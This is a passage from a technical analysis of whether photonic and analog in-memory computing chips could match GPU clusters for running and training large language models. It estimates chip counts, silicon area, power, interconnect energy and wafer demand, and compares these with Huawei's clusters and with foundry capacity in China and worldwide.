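The 40 nm flash chip needs the least area per weight of the analog chips, although it uses the oldest process in the table. Groq's digital chip needs slightly more than the flash chip, but less than a tenth as much as Hermes, the phase-change chip. Phase-change memory therefore has no density advantage over ordinary digital memory at this stage, and photonics is thousands of times worse.

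GPUs avoid the problem by keeping weights in external memory. At 4 bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, so seven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold and run the model, though slowly.

The chip counts in the table are minimums, because a real machine needs spare cells. Splitting each 8-bit weight between two 4-bit cells would double the number of Hermes chips to 477,000. Some arrays will have defects, and some chips will fail in use. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, cites 419 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained a model on 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, 238,000 chips would have about 115 interruptions a day. Analog chips run cooler and might fail less often, but the operator would still need spare chips and a way to load a failed chip's weights onto one.

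It is also unclear how well a frontier model would tolerate analog errors. *Analog Foundation Models* further trains language models to tolerate analog noise, and they then perform about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. The models include Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion. Phi-3-mini would fill 900 Hermes chips, and a trillion-weight model is more than 250 times as large.

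### What reloading takes

Lightmatter's photonic processor would have to reload its weights, since holding one model without reloading would take an impractical 15 million processors. Its electronic weights can change quickly, so memory bandwidth would limit the reloading speed. With 8-bit weights, each full load is 65,536 bytes. Memory as fast as that of China's DF1000 chip (6.4 terabytes per second) would deliver it in about 10 nanoseconds, or five cycles at the processor's 0.5 GHz clock speed. The processor could therefore stay busy if it used each load for at least five input vectors. At 10 GHz, it would need to use each load for about 100 vectors.

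Energy is a tighter limit. Fetching data from high-bandwidth memory typically takes about 4 picojoules per bit, or 32 per 8-bit weight. Lightmatter's processor uses 2.4 picojoules per multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), so fetching a weight takes as much energy as about 13 MACs.

Most optical weights and analog memory cells change much more slowly. If a core accepts *f* vectors per second, takes a time *t* to rewrite its weights, and uses each set of weights for *B* vectors, it is busy for a share

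u = B/(B + f·t)

of the time. It needs B = f·t vectors per load to be busy half the time.

| Weights | Input rate | Time to rewrite | Vectors per load to be busy half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq's digital grid | 1 GHz | 40 ns | 40 |
| Optical, heaters | 1 GHz | 2.7 µs | 2,700 |
| Optical, phase change | 1 GHz | up to 1 ms | up to 1 million |
| Heidelberg crossbar, as built | 1 GHz | 62 ms | 62 million |
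| Electronic phase change | 1.9 MHz | 2.6 ms | 4,900 |

The last row of the table assumes that a 256 by 256 array is written one row at a time, with ten one-microsecond rounds of writing and checking per row. Each row needs several rounds because one pulse rarely sets an analog cell to exactly the right conductance.

Cells also wear out. Flash typically survives 10,000 to 100,000 writes, and phase-change memory roughly a million to a billion. If an operator tried to run the model on 1% of the chips it needs, each array would have to be rewritten with 100 different sets of weights in every pass through the model, or 2,000 times a second at 20 passes a second. That would wear out the best flash in 50 seconds and a phase-change cell rated for 100 million writes in 14 hours. Rewriting would also be too slow, because 100 rewrites at 2.6 milliseconds each take 260 milliseconds, and each pass lasts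 only 50 milliseconds.

Wear hardly matters if the weights stay in place. Reloading the whole model every week, to install updates and correct drift, would write each cell only 52 times a year. Analog memory is therefore practical only for designs that hold the whole model, while photonic cores can reload if their weights are stored electronically or set by fast modulators.

### Models in which most weights sit idle

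Many frontier models now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network picks a few of them for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, as Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, for any one token.

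This makes reloading harder. If 1,000 tokens pass through a layer together, each expert receives about 31 of them. A core with heater weights needs 2,700 vectors per load, so about 86,000 tokens would have to pass through the layer together. A long prompt can supply that many, because the model reads all its tokens at once. But when the model is writing, each user supplies only one token at a time, so the core would need 86,000 simultaneous users.

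On chips that keep every weight in place, idle experts waste hardware. If a trillion-weight model used 5.5% of its weights per token, the active weights would fill about 13,000 of the 238,000 Hermes chips. The other chips could process other tokens, but their converters would take up area even when idle. *Area-Efficient In-Memory Computing for Mixture-of-Experts via Multiplexing and Caching* (2026) proposes that several arrays share one set of converters and other surrounding circuits. Sharing slows ordinary arrays, as described earlier, but causes little slowdown when the arrays hold experts that are rarely active at the same time.

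In 2021, *4K-memristor analog-grade passive crossbar circuit* pointed to experimental mixture-of-experts models with 137 billion weights and judged that flat on-chip memory could hardly hold so many. At 0.01 µm² per weight, the stacked cells of IBM and Micron's 3D NAND chip would fit a trillion weights above 0.01 square metres of silicon, compared with 8 square metres for Hermes's cells. Only one layer of the stack can be active at a time, which suits mixture-of-experts models. If each of 48 layers held part of a different expert, and the model picked 1 expert in 32, a token would need 1.5 layers on average, whereas in a model that used all its weights, every token would have to wait for all 48.

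IBM researchers simulated both kinds of language model on an abstract 3D analog memory system. The mixture-of-experts models scaled better and kept their performance despite analog noise. This is evidence that stacked memory suits these models, but the abstract system leaves out many practical problems of a real one, such as defects and failed chips.

Other designs divide the model between analog and digital hardware. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) runs most experts in analog memory, but leaves the attention layers and the experts most sensitive to noise to digital circuits. In *ThAME* (2026), Dhingra, Pal and colleagues combine ferroelectric memory, which keeps its contents without power, with ordinary DRAM. They report up to 15.7 times the speed of competing designs and up to 9.8 times the energy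 efficiency. They also list problems that storage alone cannot solve: traffic between chips is unpredictable because the choice of experts depends on the input, and each layer has to wait for its slowest expert.

### Memory for attention

A language model also has to store the keys and values of earlier tokens, which attention compares with each new one. This attention cache can take up more memory than the weights. In a model with 60 layers that stores one key vector and one value vector per layer, each 7,168 numbers long, every token adds 860,160 numbers. At 8 bits per number, a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 86 gigabytes, and a thousand users with such texts need 86 terabytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up half a terabyte at 4 bits each.

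Newer models compress the cache. Zuo and colleagues write that DeepSeek's method shrinks it by up to 93.3%, which would reduce the thousand users' cache to 5.8 terabytes, still more than ten times the size of the weights.

Keeping the cache in analog cells would therefore multiply the number of cells. Even with compression, the caches for 174 texts of this length would need as many cells as the trillion weights. The cells would also have to accept new values with every token. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) propose gain cells for this purpose in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*. A gain cell stores a value as electric charge, which is quick to write, and the array multiplies the stored values by each new query without moving them. Such cells could handle attention over short texts, but a large machine would probably also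 need ordinary digital memory for long ones.

### Why training is harder

Training changes a model's weights at every step, while running the finished model does not. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, a Lightmatter presentation by Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026), lists DeepSeek-V4 Pro as trained on 33 trillion tokens in about 85 days. If each step used 50 million tokens, training took 660,000 steps of about 11 seconds each. An analog array can easily be rewritten in 11 seconds, but flash memory would wear out before reaching 660,000 rewrites. If each rewrite took ten pulses, the resulting 6.6 million pulses would also wear out the less durable kinds of phase-change memory.

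Precision is a more basic problem. A 4-bit weight between −1 and 1 has steps of about 0.13, while a single training step might change it by 0.0001. Rounding the weight to the nearest level after each training step erases these small changes before they can add up.

The usual remedy is to keep a precise digital copy of every weight. Digital circuits add up the small changes to each weight, and the chip rewrites the analog cell only when they amount to a full step in the cell's value. *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory* tested this approach on a prototype phase-change chip and simulated larger networks. The approach also solves the wear problem. In the example, a cell would need at least 1,300 small changes for each rewrite, so 660,000 training steps would cause at most about 500 rewrites. But at 32 bits per weight, the digital copy of a trillion-weight model takes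 up 4 terabytes, eight times as much as the 4-bit weights.

Training also requires three matrix products of about the same size for each layer, one of which does not use the stored weights. The first calculates the outputs, the second passes the errors back through the same weights, and the third multiplies the errors by the inputs to find how each weight should change. An analog array can do the first two if it has converters on both its rows and its columns. The third multiplies two matrices that are new at every step, so a digital chip would have to do it. Even if the analog part took no time, training could be at most three times as fast as on the digital chip alone.

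Photonic cores that stream both matrices through fast modulators can compute all three products. Their limited precision is a problem, though, because training usually needs more precision than running a model does.

### Traffic between chips

Splitting a layer over many chips means sending its inputs to all of them and collecting the results. Suppose *k* chips form a square grid and share a *d* by *d* matrix. Each chip needs *d*/√*k* inputs and produces *d*/√*k* partial sums, so for every token the chips exchange

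2d√k

numbers in total. With *d* = 8,192, the matrix fills 16 Hermes chips, each holding a block of 2,048 by 2,048. They exchange 65,536 numbers per token, four times as many as a single chip that held the whole matrix.

For a chip that holds an *m* by *m* block, the energy the links use per MAC is

E = ε(b_in + b_out)/m

where ε is the energy per bit, and b_in and b_out are the number of bits in each input and each partial sum. The total size of the model drops out. What counts is how much of the matrix fits on one chip.

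The table gives typical, rounded energies for different links. The reach of the copper and optical links comes from Madhavan and colleagues.

| Link | Reach | Energy per bit | Example of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a package | millimetres to centimetres | 0.5 pJ | 51 terabits per second between the DF1000's logic and its memory |
| Copper | about 1 m | 5 pJ | 14.4 to 28.8 terabits per second per GPU, both directions |
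| Optical, plug-in modules | up to 1 km | 15 pJ or more | 0.8 terabits per second per module |
| Optical, next to the chip | up to 1 km | about 5 pJ | 7.2 terabits per second for Huawei's Hi-ONE |

Huawei's figures support the value for plug-in modules. The company says 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace 48,000 modules of 800 gigabits per second and save over 550 kilowatts. The saving is about 14 picojoules per bit at the modules' full capacity, so the modules must use at least that much. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules instead, but 48,000 better matches the combined capacity of the Hi-ONE units.

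With 8-bit inputs and 16-bit partial sums, the links compare with the arithmetic as follows.

| Chip | Block it holds | Arithmetic per MAC | In-package links | Copper | Plug-in optics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | 256 × 256 | 2.4 pJ | 0.05 pJ | 0.47 pJ | 1.4 pJ |
| MEGATRON, array only | 512 × 512 | 0.035 pJ | 0.02 pJ | 0.23 pJ | 0.70 pJ |
| Hermes | 2,048 × 2,048 | 0.81 pJ | 0.006 pJ | 0.06 pJ | 0.18 pJ |

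Links matter least for Hermes because each chip holds a large block and its arithmetic is not especially efficient. For MEGATRON, plug-in optics would use 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Putting 64 of its arrays on one chip would cut the traffic per MAC to an eighth, but the optics would still use 2.5 times as much. The more efficient an array is, the larger the chip or package around it has to be to keep link energy from cancelling the saving.

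These figures count each bit once, but a message in a large network usually crosses several links. In Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, a message crosses four links as it goes from a processor to a switch on the same board, then to a second switch in another rack, a third switch, and the receiving processor.

Bandwidth is the bigger problem for photonic cores. At 0.5 GHz, Lightmatter's processor would exchange about 3 terabits per second with its neighbours. Matching the throughput of one H100 would take 30 of these processors. Their combined traffic would be 92 terabits per second, more than three times what the fastest copper connections in the table provide for a GPU. Raising the clock rate to 10 GHz would increase both compute density and traffic twentyfold. Hermes needs only about 0.09 terabits per second because it accepts new inputs slowly.

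Distance also cancels most of the speed advantage of computing with light. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, Huawei, 2025) gives a delay of 2.1 microseconds between processors in different cabinets. Lightelligence's PACE could complete 700 of its 3-nanosecond cycles in that time. If every layer has to wait for data from another cabinet, cutting the multiplication time from 100 nanoseconds to 3 barely reduces the total delay.

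Fixed weights simplify the network in one respect, because a chip that always holds the same part of the same layer sends data mostly to the chips that hold the next layer. The designer can place those chips side by side and connect them with short, cheap links. A mixture-of-experts model loses much of this advantage because any token may need any expert.

### Huawei's clusters of weaker chips

Huawei has tried to compensate for weaker chips by using more of them, though its chips are digital and made on an advanced process. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C processors across 16 racks. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, report that each processor is about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, and that most contain 7 nm dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

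At 16 bits, Huawei's CloudMatrix cluster performs 300,000 TOPS, compared with 180,000 for Nvidia's GB200 rack of 72 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists the cluster's power draw as 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack's as 145, so the cluster uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Patel and colleagues now put that ratio at 2.5.

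The optical links seem to account for only a small part of the extra power. The system has 6,912 optical modules of 400 gigabits per second, or 18 per processor. At 15 picojoules per bit, they would draw 41 kilowatts, about 7% of the total. The network also needs a lot of silicon. Zuo and colleagues describe 7 switch chips on each of the 48 boards and another 112 in separate switch racks, which makes 448 for 384 processors.

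This works well on a real model. Zuo and colleagues, who work for Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow, ran DeepSeek-R1 with one expert on each die. When writing text, each processor produced 1,943 tokens per second, slightly more than the average of 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for Nvidia's H800. The comparison probably favors Huawei somewhat, because its figure comes from a test and DeepSeek's comes from everyday operation. At 37 billion MACs per token, 1,943 tokens per second uses only about a tenth of the peak 8-bit speed of Huawei's processor. Writing text depends more on memory and communication than on arithmetic, so extra TOPS from a photonic or analog core would do little to speed it up.

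Huawei has since built larger systems. The table shows peak speeds at 8 bits.

| | GB200 rack | CloudMatrix 384 | Rubin rack | Ascend 950, as shown in July 2026 | Ascend 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 | 384 | 72 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Total TOPS | 360,000 | 578,000 | 1.26 million | 1 million | 8 million |
| TOPS per processor | 5,000 | 1,500 | 17,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 130 to 166 kW, GPUs only | – | – |

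The newer systems are smaller than Huawei planned. In 2025, Xu announced up to 8,192 processors for the Ascend 950 generation and 15,488 for the Ascend 960. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives maximums of 1,024 and 4,096. 陶 still describes the Ascend 950 system as expandable to 8,192, but the machine on display had 1,024 processors in 16 cabinets. That machine has 14 times as many processors as a Rubin rack but about 80% of its throughput. A CloudMatrix 384 was faster than the Nvidia rack of its day with only five times as many processors.

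Customers use these systems. TechNode reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems of the Ascend 910C generation, and its article *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the start date for an Ascend 950 cloud service in China. The largest sites are still modest by American standards. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

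According to 财经网, Huawei says that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of 100,000 processors built from ordinary servers. In the company's simulations, grouping the processors into units of 4,096 improved their utilisation by a factor of 2.75. Eliminating a 40% share would give a factor of only 1.67, so either communication took much more than 40% of the time in the simulated cluster or part of the gain came from elsewhere. In Lightmatter's simulations, Madhavan and colleagues calculate that current GPUs could read prompts 2.2 to 2.9 times as fast with four times the bandwidth and groups of 1,152 GPUs instead of 72. Both companies sell the links they recommend, but both sets of results indicate that optics can help AI clusters without doing any of the multiplication.

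Systems built from photonic or analog chips would have to join far more chips than Huawei's systems do. An Ascend 910C is 23 times as fast as Lightmatter's photonic processor and over 90 times as fast as Hermes in its accurate mode. Matching the speed of one CloudMatrix 384 at 8 bits would take 8,800 Lightmatter processors or 36,000 Hermes chips. Holding a trillion weights would take 58 times as many Hermes chips as there are processors in an Ascend 960 system. Chips like the MLX300 make this more manageable, because with 64 of them on a board, a trillion weights would fit on 244 boards, fewer than the number of processors in a CloudMatrix 384.

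## Area, chips, power and wafers needed to match a GPU cluster

The speed, area and power of the chips described so far are enough for an estimate of how large a machine would have to be to match a GPU cluster. The estimate has four steps:

processors = target TPP ÷ TPP per processor

silicon area = processors × area per processor

power = processors × power per processor

wafers = dies needed ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

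A die is a single chip cut from a wafer, and yield is the share of dies that work. The results are minimums, because they leave out networking, cooling and, for most of the chips, external memory.

### Lightmatter's processor, step by step

Lightmatter's photonic processor performs 65.5 TOPS in a 16-bit format, which gives 65.5 × 16 = 1,048 TPP. The small reference cluster has 12 million TPP, so matching it takes 12,000,000 ÷ 1,048, or about 11,450 processors. Lightmatter has built a rack with 64 processors, and 11,450 would fill 179 such racks.

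The four photonic dies in each processor cover 1,398 mm², so the machine needs 16 m² of photonic silicon. Each processor uses 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, so the machine draws 0.9 megawatts. If that figure excludes the electricity that powers the lasers, the total is about 1.1 megawatts.

A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of 70,700 mm². Dividing that by the 349 mm² of one die gives 202, but rectangular dies do not fill a round wafer. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is

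dies per wafer = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* the area of a die. The second term is the loss at the edge. For this die the formula gives 202 − 36 = 166. The machine has 45,800 photonic dies, so it needs about 280 wafers before any loss to defects.

These figures treat the processor as 16-bit, which is generous because its analog multiplication is less precise than the number format around it. Treating it as 8-bit halves its TPP and doubles the requirements to 22,900 processors, 32 m², 1.8 megawatts and 550 wafers.

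The 758 H100s in the small cluster contain 0.62 m² of silicon, draw 0.53 megawatts and require 12 wafers. Even with the 16-bit credit, the photonic machine needs 26 times as much silicon and 1.7 times as much power. The gap is wider for the newest GPUs, since the 86 Rubins that reach the same TPP contain at most 0.15 m² of main silicon and draw at most 0.2 megawatts.

The 16 m² also excludes the control chips. If the 50 billion transistors in each package occupy about 2,000 mm² on a 12 to 16 nm process, the machine needs another 23 m² of silicon, or roughly 400 more wafers. At 28 nm, the same transistors would take 44 m² and about 800 wafers.

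The large reference cluster has 1,319 times the TPP of the small one. Matching it would take about 15 million Lightmatter processors with 21,000 m² of photonic silicon. They would draw 1.2 gigawatts and use about 360,000 photonic wafers, compared with 0.7 gigawatts and about 16,000 wafers for a million H100s.

### The same steps for four other chips

The export formula uses the longer bit length when a chip's inputs and weights differ. It therefore uses 8 bits for the analog chips Hermes and MEGATRON, which have 8-bit inputs and weights of about 4 bits.

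In its accurate mode, Hermes performs 16.1 TOPS, or 129 TPP, so matching the small cluster takes 93,000 chips. MEGATRON has 21 TPP, so matching the cluster takes 568,000 chips, but they are so small that their total area is less than half that of the Hermes chips. A product would put many such arrays on one die instead of cutting and packaging them separately.

Google's first TPU is used here as an example of a digital chip made at 28 nm. It has 92 × 8 = 736 TPP, so 16,300 of them would match the small cluster. If each die has the largest area that fits Google's description, the chips would cover 5.4 m² and need 93 wafers, a third of the number of photonic wafers that Lightmatter's processor needs.

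The optimistic photonic estimate uses ADEPT, the simulated 128 by 128 mesh. ADEPT is a better basis than the highest published densities because its 706 mm² include memory and digital logic. Each chip would reach 328 TOPS at 8 bits, so matching the small cluster would take 4,570 chips, with 3.2 m² of silicon and a power draw of 0.1 megawatts. ADEPT would need electromechanical phase shifters with extremely low loss, and nobody has built such a mesh at this size.

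Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give upper bounds of 10 TOPS/mm² and 10 TOPS per watt for an MZI mesh. These would shrink the small cluster to 0.15 m², matching Rubin's area, and 0.15 megawatts. But no single core reaches both bounds, and the bounds exclude memory. Copies of the largest heater-tuned mesh that the study's lasers could supply at 10 GHz would take up 0.65 m², slightly more than the H100s.

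The table puts the results together. Wafer counts are for 300 mm wafers, with each ADEPT chip counted as one die.

| | H100 | Lightmatter (photonic dies) | Hermes | MEGATRON | TPU | ADEPT (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4 nm | 12 nm control logic | 14 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm | 90 nm optics, 22 nm electronics |
| Bits credited | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| TPP per processor | 15,832 | 1,048 | 129 | 21 | 736 | 2,624 |
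| **Small cluster** | | | | | | |
| Processors | 758 | 11,450 | 93,000 | 568,000 | 16,300 | 4,570 |
| Silicon | 0.62 m² | 16 m² | 13 m² | 6.5 m² | 5.4 m² | 3.2 m² |
| Power | 0.53 MW | 0.9 MW | 0.6 MW | 0.03 MW | 1.2 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Wafers before yield loss | 12 | 280 | 210 | 95 | 93 | 61 |
| Range of wafers | 13 to 24 | 310 to 4,400 | 240 to 3,400 | 105 to 1,500 | 100 to 740 | 70 to 980 |
| **Large cluster** | | | | | | |
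| Processors | 1 million | 15 million | 123 million | 750 million | 22 million | 6 million |
| Silicon | 814 m² | 21,000 m² | 18,000 m² | 8,500 m² | 7,100 m² | 4,300 m² |
| Power | 0.7 GW | 1.2 GW | 0.8 GW | 0.03 GW | 1.6 GW | 0.13 GW |
| Wafers before yield loss | 16,000 | 360,000 | 280,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| Range of wafers | 18,000 to 32,000 | 400,000 to 5.8 million | 310,000 to 4.5 million | 140,000 to 2 million | 140,000 to 980,000 | 90,000 to 1.3 million |

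The power figures for the two analog chips cover only the arrays and the circuits around them. At the efficiency measured for a whole network layer, the small cluster of Hermes chips would draw 2.5 megawatts instead of 0.6. If full operation also quadrupled the MEGATRON chips' power, they would still draw only 0.1 megawatts in total, so low power is the best argument for the analog chips. The 1.2 megawatts for the TPUs assumes that each chip draws its rated power. At the 40 watts a TPU drew when busy, the total would be 0.65 megawatts.

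A builder who could use a 14 nm process would do much better with digital logic. Groq's chip has 6,560 TPP, so 1,830 of these chips would match the small cluster. They would need 25 wafers, contain 1.3 m² of silicon and draw 0.55 megawatts, which is about twice the H100s' silicon and nearly the same power.

### Yield, precision and useful work

The ranges in the table assume a yield of 50 to 90%. A simple model of yield treats defects as random specks on the wafer:

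Y = e^(−AD)

where *A* is the die's area and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a plausible figure for a well-run mature process, 70% of Lightmatter's photonic dies would work. With 0.2, only half would. MEGATRON's die is so small that its yield would be about 98% even then, so the top of its range is too pessimistic. An H100 would have a yield of 44% at 0.1 defects, but Nvidia can switch off faulty blocks and sell the rest of the chip.

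Photonic dies might have a lower yield than the model suggests, because a die without specks can still have a waveguide of slightly the wrong width. If one weight in 10,000 were faulty, as in the earlier example, 19% of the cores would be perfect, and matching the cluster would take about 1,450 wafers instead of 280. Spare rows and columns could make many of the imperfect cores usable.

The upper ends of the ranges are calculated with half the credited precision for the photonic and analog chips, which gives 8 bits for Lightmatter and 4 bits for Hermes, MEGATRON and ADEPT. The TPU and the H100 stay at 8 bits because their digital multipliers are that precise.

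Peak throughput overstates the useful work these machines would do. GPUs in large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of their peak. Other chips often do worse, like Groq's at about a fifth and the TPU at no more than 15% on the networks described earlier. If a GPU reaches 40% and a rival chip with the same peak reaches 10%, it takes four times as many of the rival chips to do the same work. The upper ends of the ranges include this factor. A regulator who counts TPP would not see this difference in utilization.

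The top of each range comes from multiplying all the unfavourable assumptions together, so the true figure is probably well below it. The bottom assumes that the photonic or analog chip uses its multipliers as fully as a GPU does, which none of the photonic processors has shown on a large model.

The analog chips in the small cluster would also have too little storage for a frontier model. The 93,000 Hermes chips would hold about 390 billion weights. Holding a trillion weights would take 238,000 chips, raising the wafer count from 210 to about 550. MEGATRON would need about 630 wafers instead of 95. Storage does not limit the large cluster, because its 123 million Hermes chips could hold the same trillion-weight model over 500 times.

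### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time for Lightmatter's processor in the small cluster.

| Change | Photonic wafers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits, 0.5 GHz, no yield loss) | 280 | – |
| Clock at 5 GHz instead of 0.5 | 28 | one tenth |
| 2,500 µm² per MAC instead of 21,300 | 32 | about one ninth |
| A quarter of the GPU's utilisation | 1,100 | 4 times |
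| Control chips counted, at 12 to 16 nm | 680 in total | 2.4 times |
| Credit for 8 bits instead of 16 | 550 | 2 times |
| Yield of 50% | 550 | 2 times |

Clock rate has the largest effect, closely followed by area per MAC. The table uses the area per MAC that Lightmatter gave in 2020. Both inputs determine compute density, so an error in density changes the result more than an error in any other input. Published photonic densities range from the 0.047 TOPS/mm² measured on Lightmatter's dies to the simulated bound of 10 TOPS/mm², a factor of more than 200. Precision, yield and utilisation together account for a factor of about 14.

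The existing processor's clock rate and area are known, and utilisation is the largest uncertainty. Utilisation is also the hardest for outsiders to estimate, because it depends on the software, the memory and the model being run.

A faster clock would not save power to the same degree. If each processor's power rose in proportion to its clock speed, a 5 GHz version would draw about 800 watts and the small cluster would still need 0.9 megawatts. The heat would be manageable, at about 0.6 watts per square millimetre of photonic silicon, less than in an H100. But converters become less efficient at higher speeds, so the cluster's actual power use could well be higher.

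The clock rate also determines whether the optics need fewer wafers than 28 nm digital logic. Lightmatter's photonic dies would have to run at 1.5 GHz to match the TPU's 93 wafers if credited with 16-bit precision, or at 3 GHz if credited with 8-bit. Including the control chips raises both clock rates considerably.

### Wafers from ordinary factories

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could make the small cluster's wafers with a tiny fraction of its capacity. According to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), it could process 1.1168 million wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026. The company counts in 8-inch (200 mm) equivalents, and a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this is about 496,000 wafers of 300 mm. The 93 wafers for a small cluster of TPUs would take up about eight minutes of that capacity. Factories usually process wafers in lots of 25, so the order would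 be four lots.

National and world totals are far larger. In 2023, the industry association SEMI forecast that China would have capacity for 2.4 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026, a quarter of the world's, which implies a world total of about 9.6 million. 快科技's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席* (2026) gives another SEMI forecast of an additional 7.7 million 8-inch wafers a month worldwide, 1.7 million of them from Chinese companies. Most 8-inch lines go no finer than about 90 nm, which is too coarse for a 28 nm digital chip but good enough for many photonic ones.

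SEMI (2024) forecast a total of 33.7 million 8-inch equivalent wafers a month across all wafer sizes for 2025, and SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) expects growth of 5% in 2026. Together, these imply about 15.7 million 300 mm equivalents a month in 2026. Very little of this is on advanced processes. SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025) reports that processes of 7 nm and newer would pass 1 million wafers a month in 2026.

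The remaining capacity of 14.7 million wafers a month is not all available for AI chips, because it includes memory factories and processes between 7 and 28 nm. But even if only a tenth of it could make mature logic, that would still be nearly 1.5 million wafers a month, enough for the large cluster of TPUs in two and a half days.

The table shows how long different groups of factories would need for the large cluster if they made nothing else and every die worked.

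| Factories | 300 mm wafers a month | Lightmatter's photonic dies (360,000 wafers) | 28 nm TPUs (120,000 wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 300 mm lines | 9.6 million | 1 day | 9 hours |
| China, 300 mm lines | 2.4 million | 5 days | 1.5 days |
| SMIC | 496,000 | 22 days | 7 days |

The column for photonic dies is hypothetical, because most of these lines cannot yet make optical parts. Lightmatter's control chips would be the heavier load on ordinary factories. At 28 nm, the control chips for the large cluster would take about a million wafers, or two months of SMIC's entire capacity. Building the cluster with photonics would use eight times as many mature-node wafers as building it with TPUs, not counting the photonic wafers.

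SMIC's capacity is also almost fully booked. 凤凰网 puts its utilisation at 97.3%, which leaves room for about 13,000 more wafers a month in theory and probably fewer in practice. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Chinese contract chipmakers showed they could fill their mature lines and raise prices. A large new order would therefore displace existing ones, which at SMIC are mostly domestic, since Chinese customers bring in 90.8% of its revenue.

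Spread over a year, the 120,000 wafers for the TPUs come to 10,000 a month, or 2% of SMIC's capacity. SMIC added about 9,000 wafers a month of capacity in the third quarter alone. The top of the TPU's range, 980,000 wafers, would take up about a sixth of SMIC's capacity for a year. A government that wanted the chips could arrange that, but it would noticeably reduce the supply of chips to makers of cars, appliances and phones.

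Wafer price is not much of an obstacle either. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer, or about $2,270 per 300 mm wafer. At that average price, wafers would cost $210,000 for the small TPU cluster and about $280 million for the large one. Wafers at 28 nm probably cost more than the average, and packaging, memory, boards and buildings would add far more to the total.

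### The much smaller capacity for photonic wafers

Photonic wafers need steps that ordinary logic does not, such as growing germanium for the photodetectors, and few factories offer these steps in volume. TrendForce's *TSMC PIC Capacity Seen Surging to 25K Wafers/Month by 2028* (2026) cites investors' estimates that TSMC's photonic capacity would grow from about 500 wafers a month to 10,000 in the second quarter of 2026, 15,000 in the fourth and at least 25,000 by 2028.

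At 15,000 wafers a month, the small cluster's 280 photonic wafers would take about half a day to make. The large cluster's 360,000 would take two years, assuming no defects and no other customers. At a yield of 50%, that would double to four years. ADEPT would need about 80,000 wafers for the large cluster, but most of that silicon is memory and logic, which ordinary factories could make. The photonic part should take no more than a few months at the same rate.

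Nobody publishes a reliable world total for silicon photonics wafers. The blog Live in the Future's *Tower Semi Just Spent $920M on Silicon Photonics Fabs* uses company statements to estimate a combined total in the low hundreds of thousands of wafers a year for Tower, STMicroelectronics, GlobalFoundries and smaller makers. If the true figure is between 200,000 and 400,000, these companies would need 11 to 22 months to make the wafers for the large cluster. At the blog's estimate of $3,000 to $5,000 per wafer, they would cost $1.1 to $1.8 billion. Both figures are rough, but they would have to be too high by a factor of ten or more for a photonic machine of this size to be a routine order.

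Much of the new capacity already has buyers, because AI data centres need photonic chips for the optical links between their processors. Live in the Future reports that customers have reserved over 70% of Tower's new capacity through 2028 and all of STMicroelectronics' expansion. Tower is also converting a factory in Japan to 300 mm photonic wafers, but full production is not due until the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Evertiq's *Tower Semiconductor announces capacity expansion in Japan* (2026). Even at a factory with room, a customer with a new design would wait another 9 to 15 months for process development and testing, by Live in the Future's estimate.

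These limits would slow a machine's growth but not permanently cap its size. TrendForce's *Mass Production and Capacity Expansion Accelerate, Reshaping the Foundry Landscape* points out that photonics can reuse existing 12-inch factories, equipment and expertise. TSMC's estimated thirtyfold expansion shows how quickly a strong manufacturer can convert production lines when demand exists.

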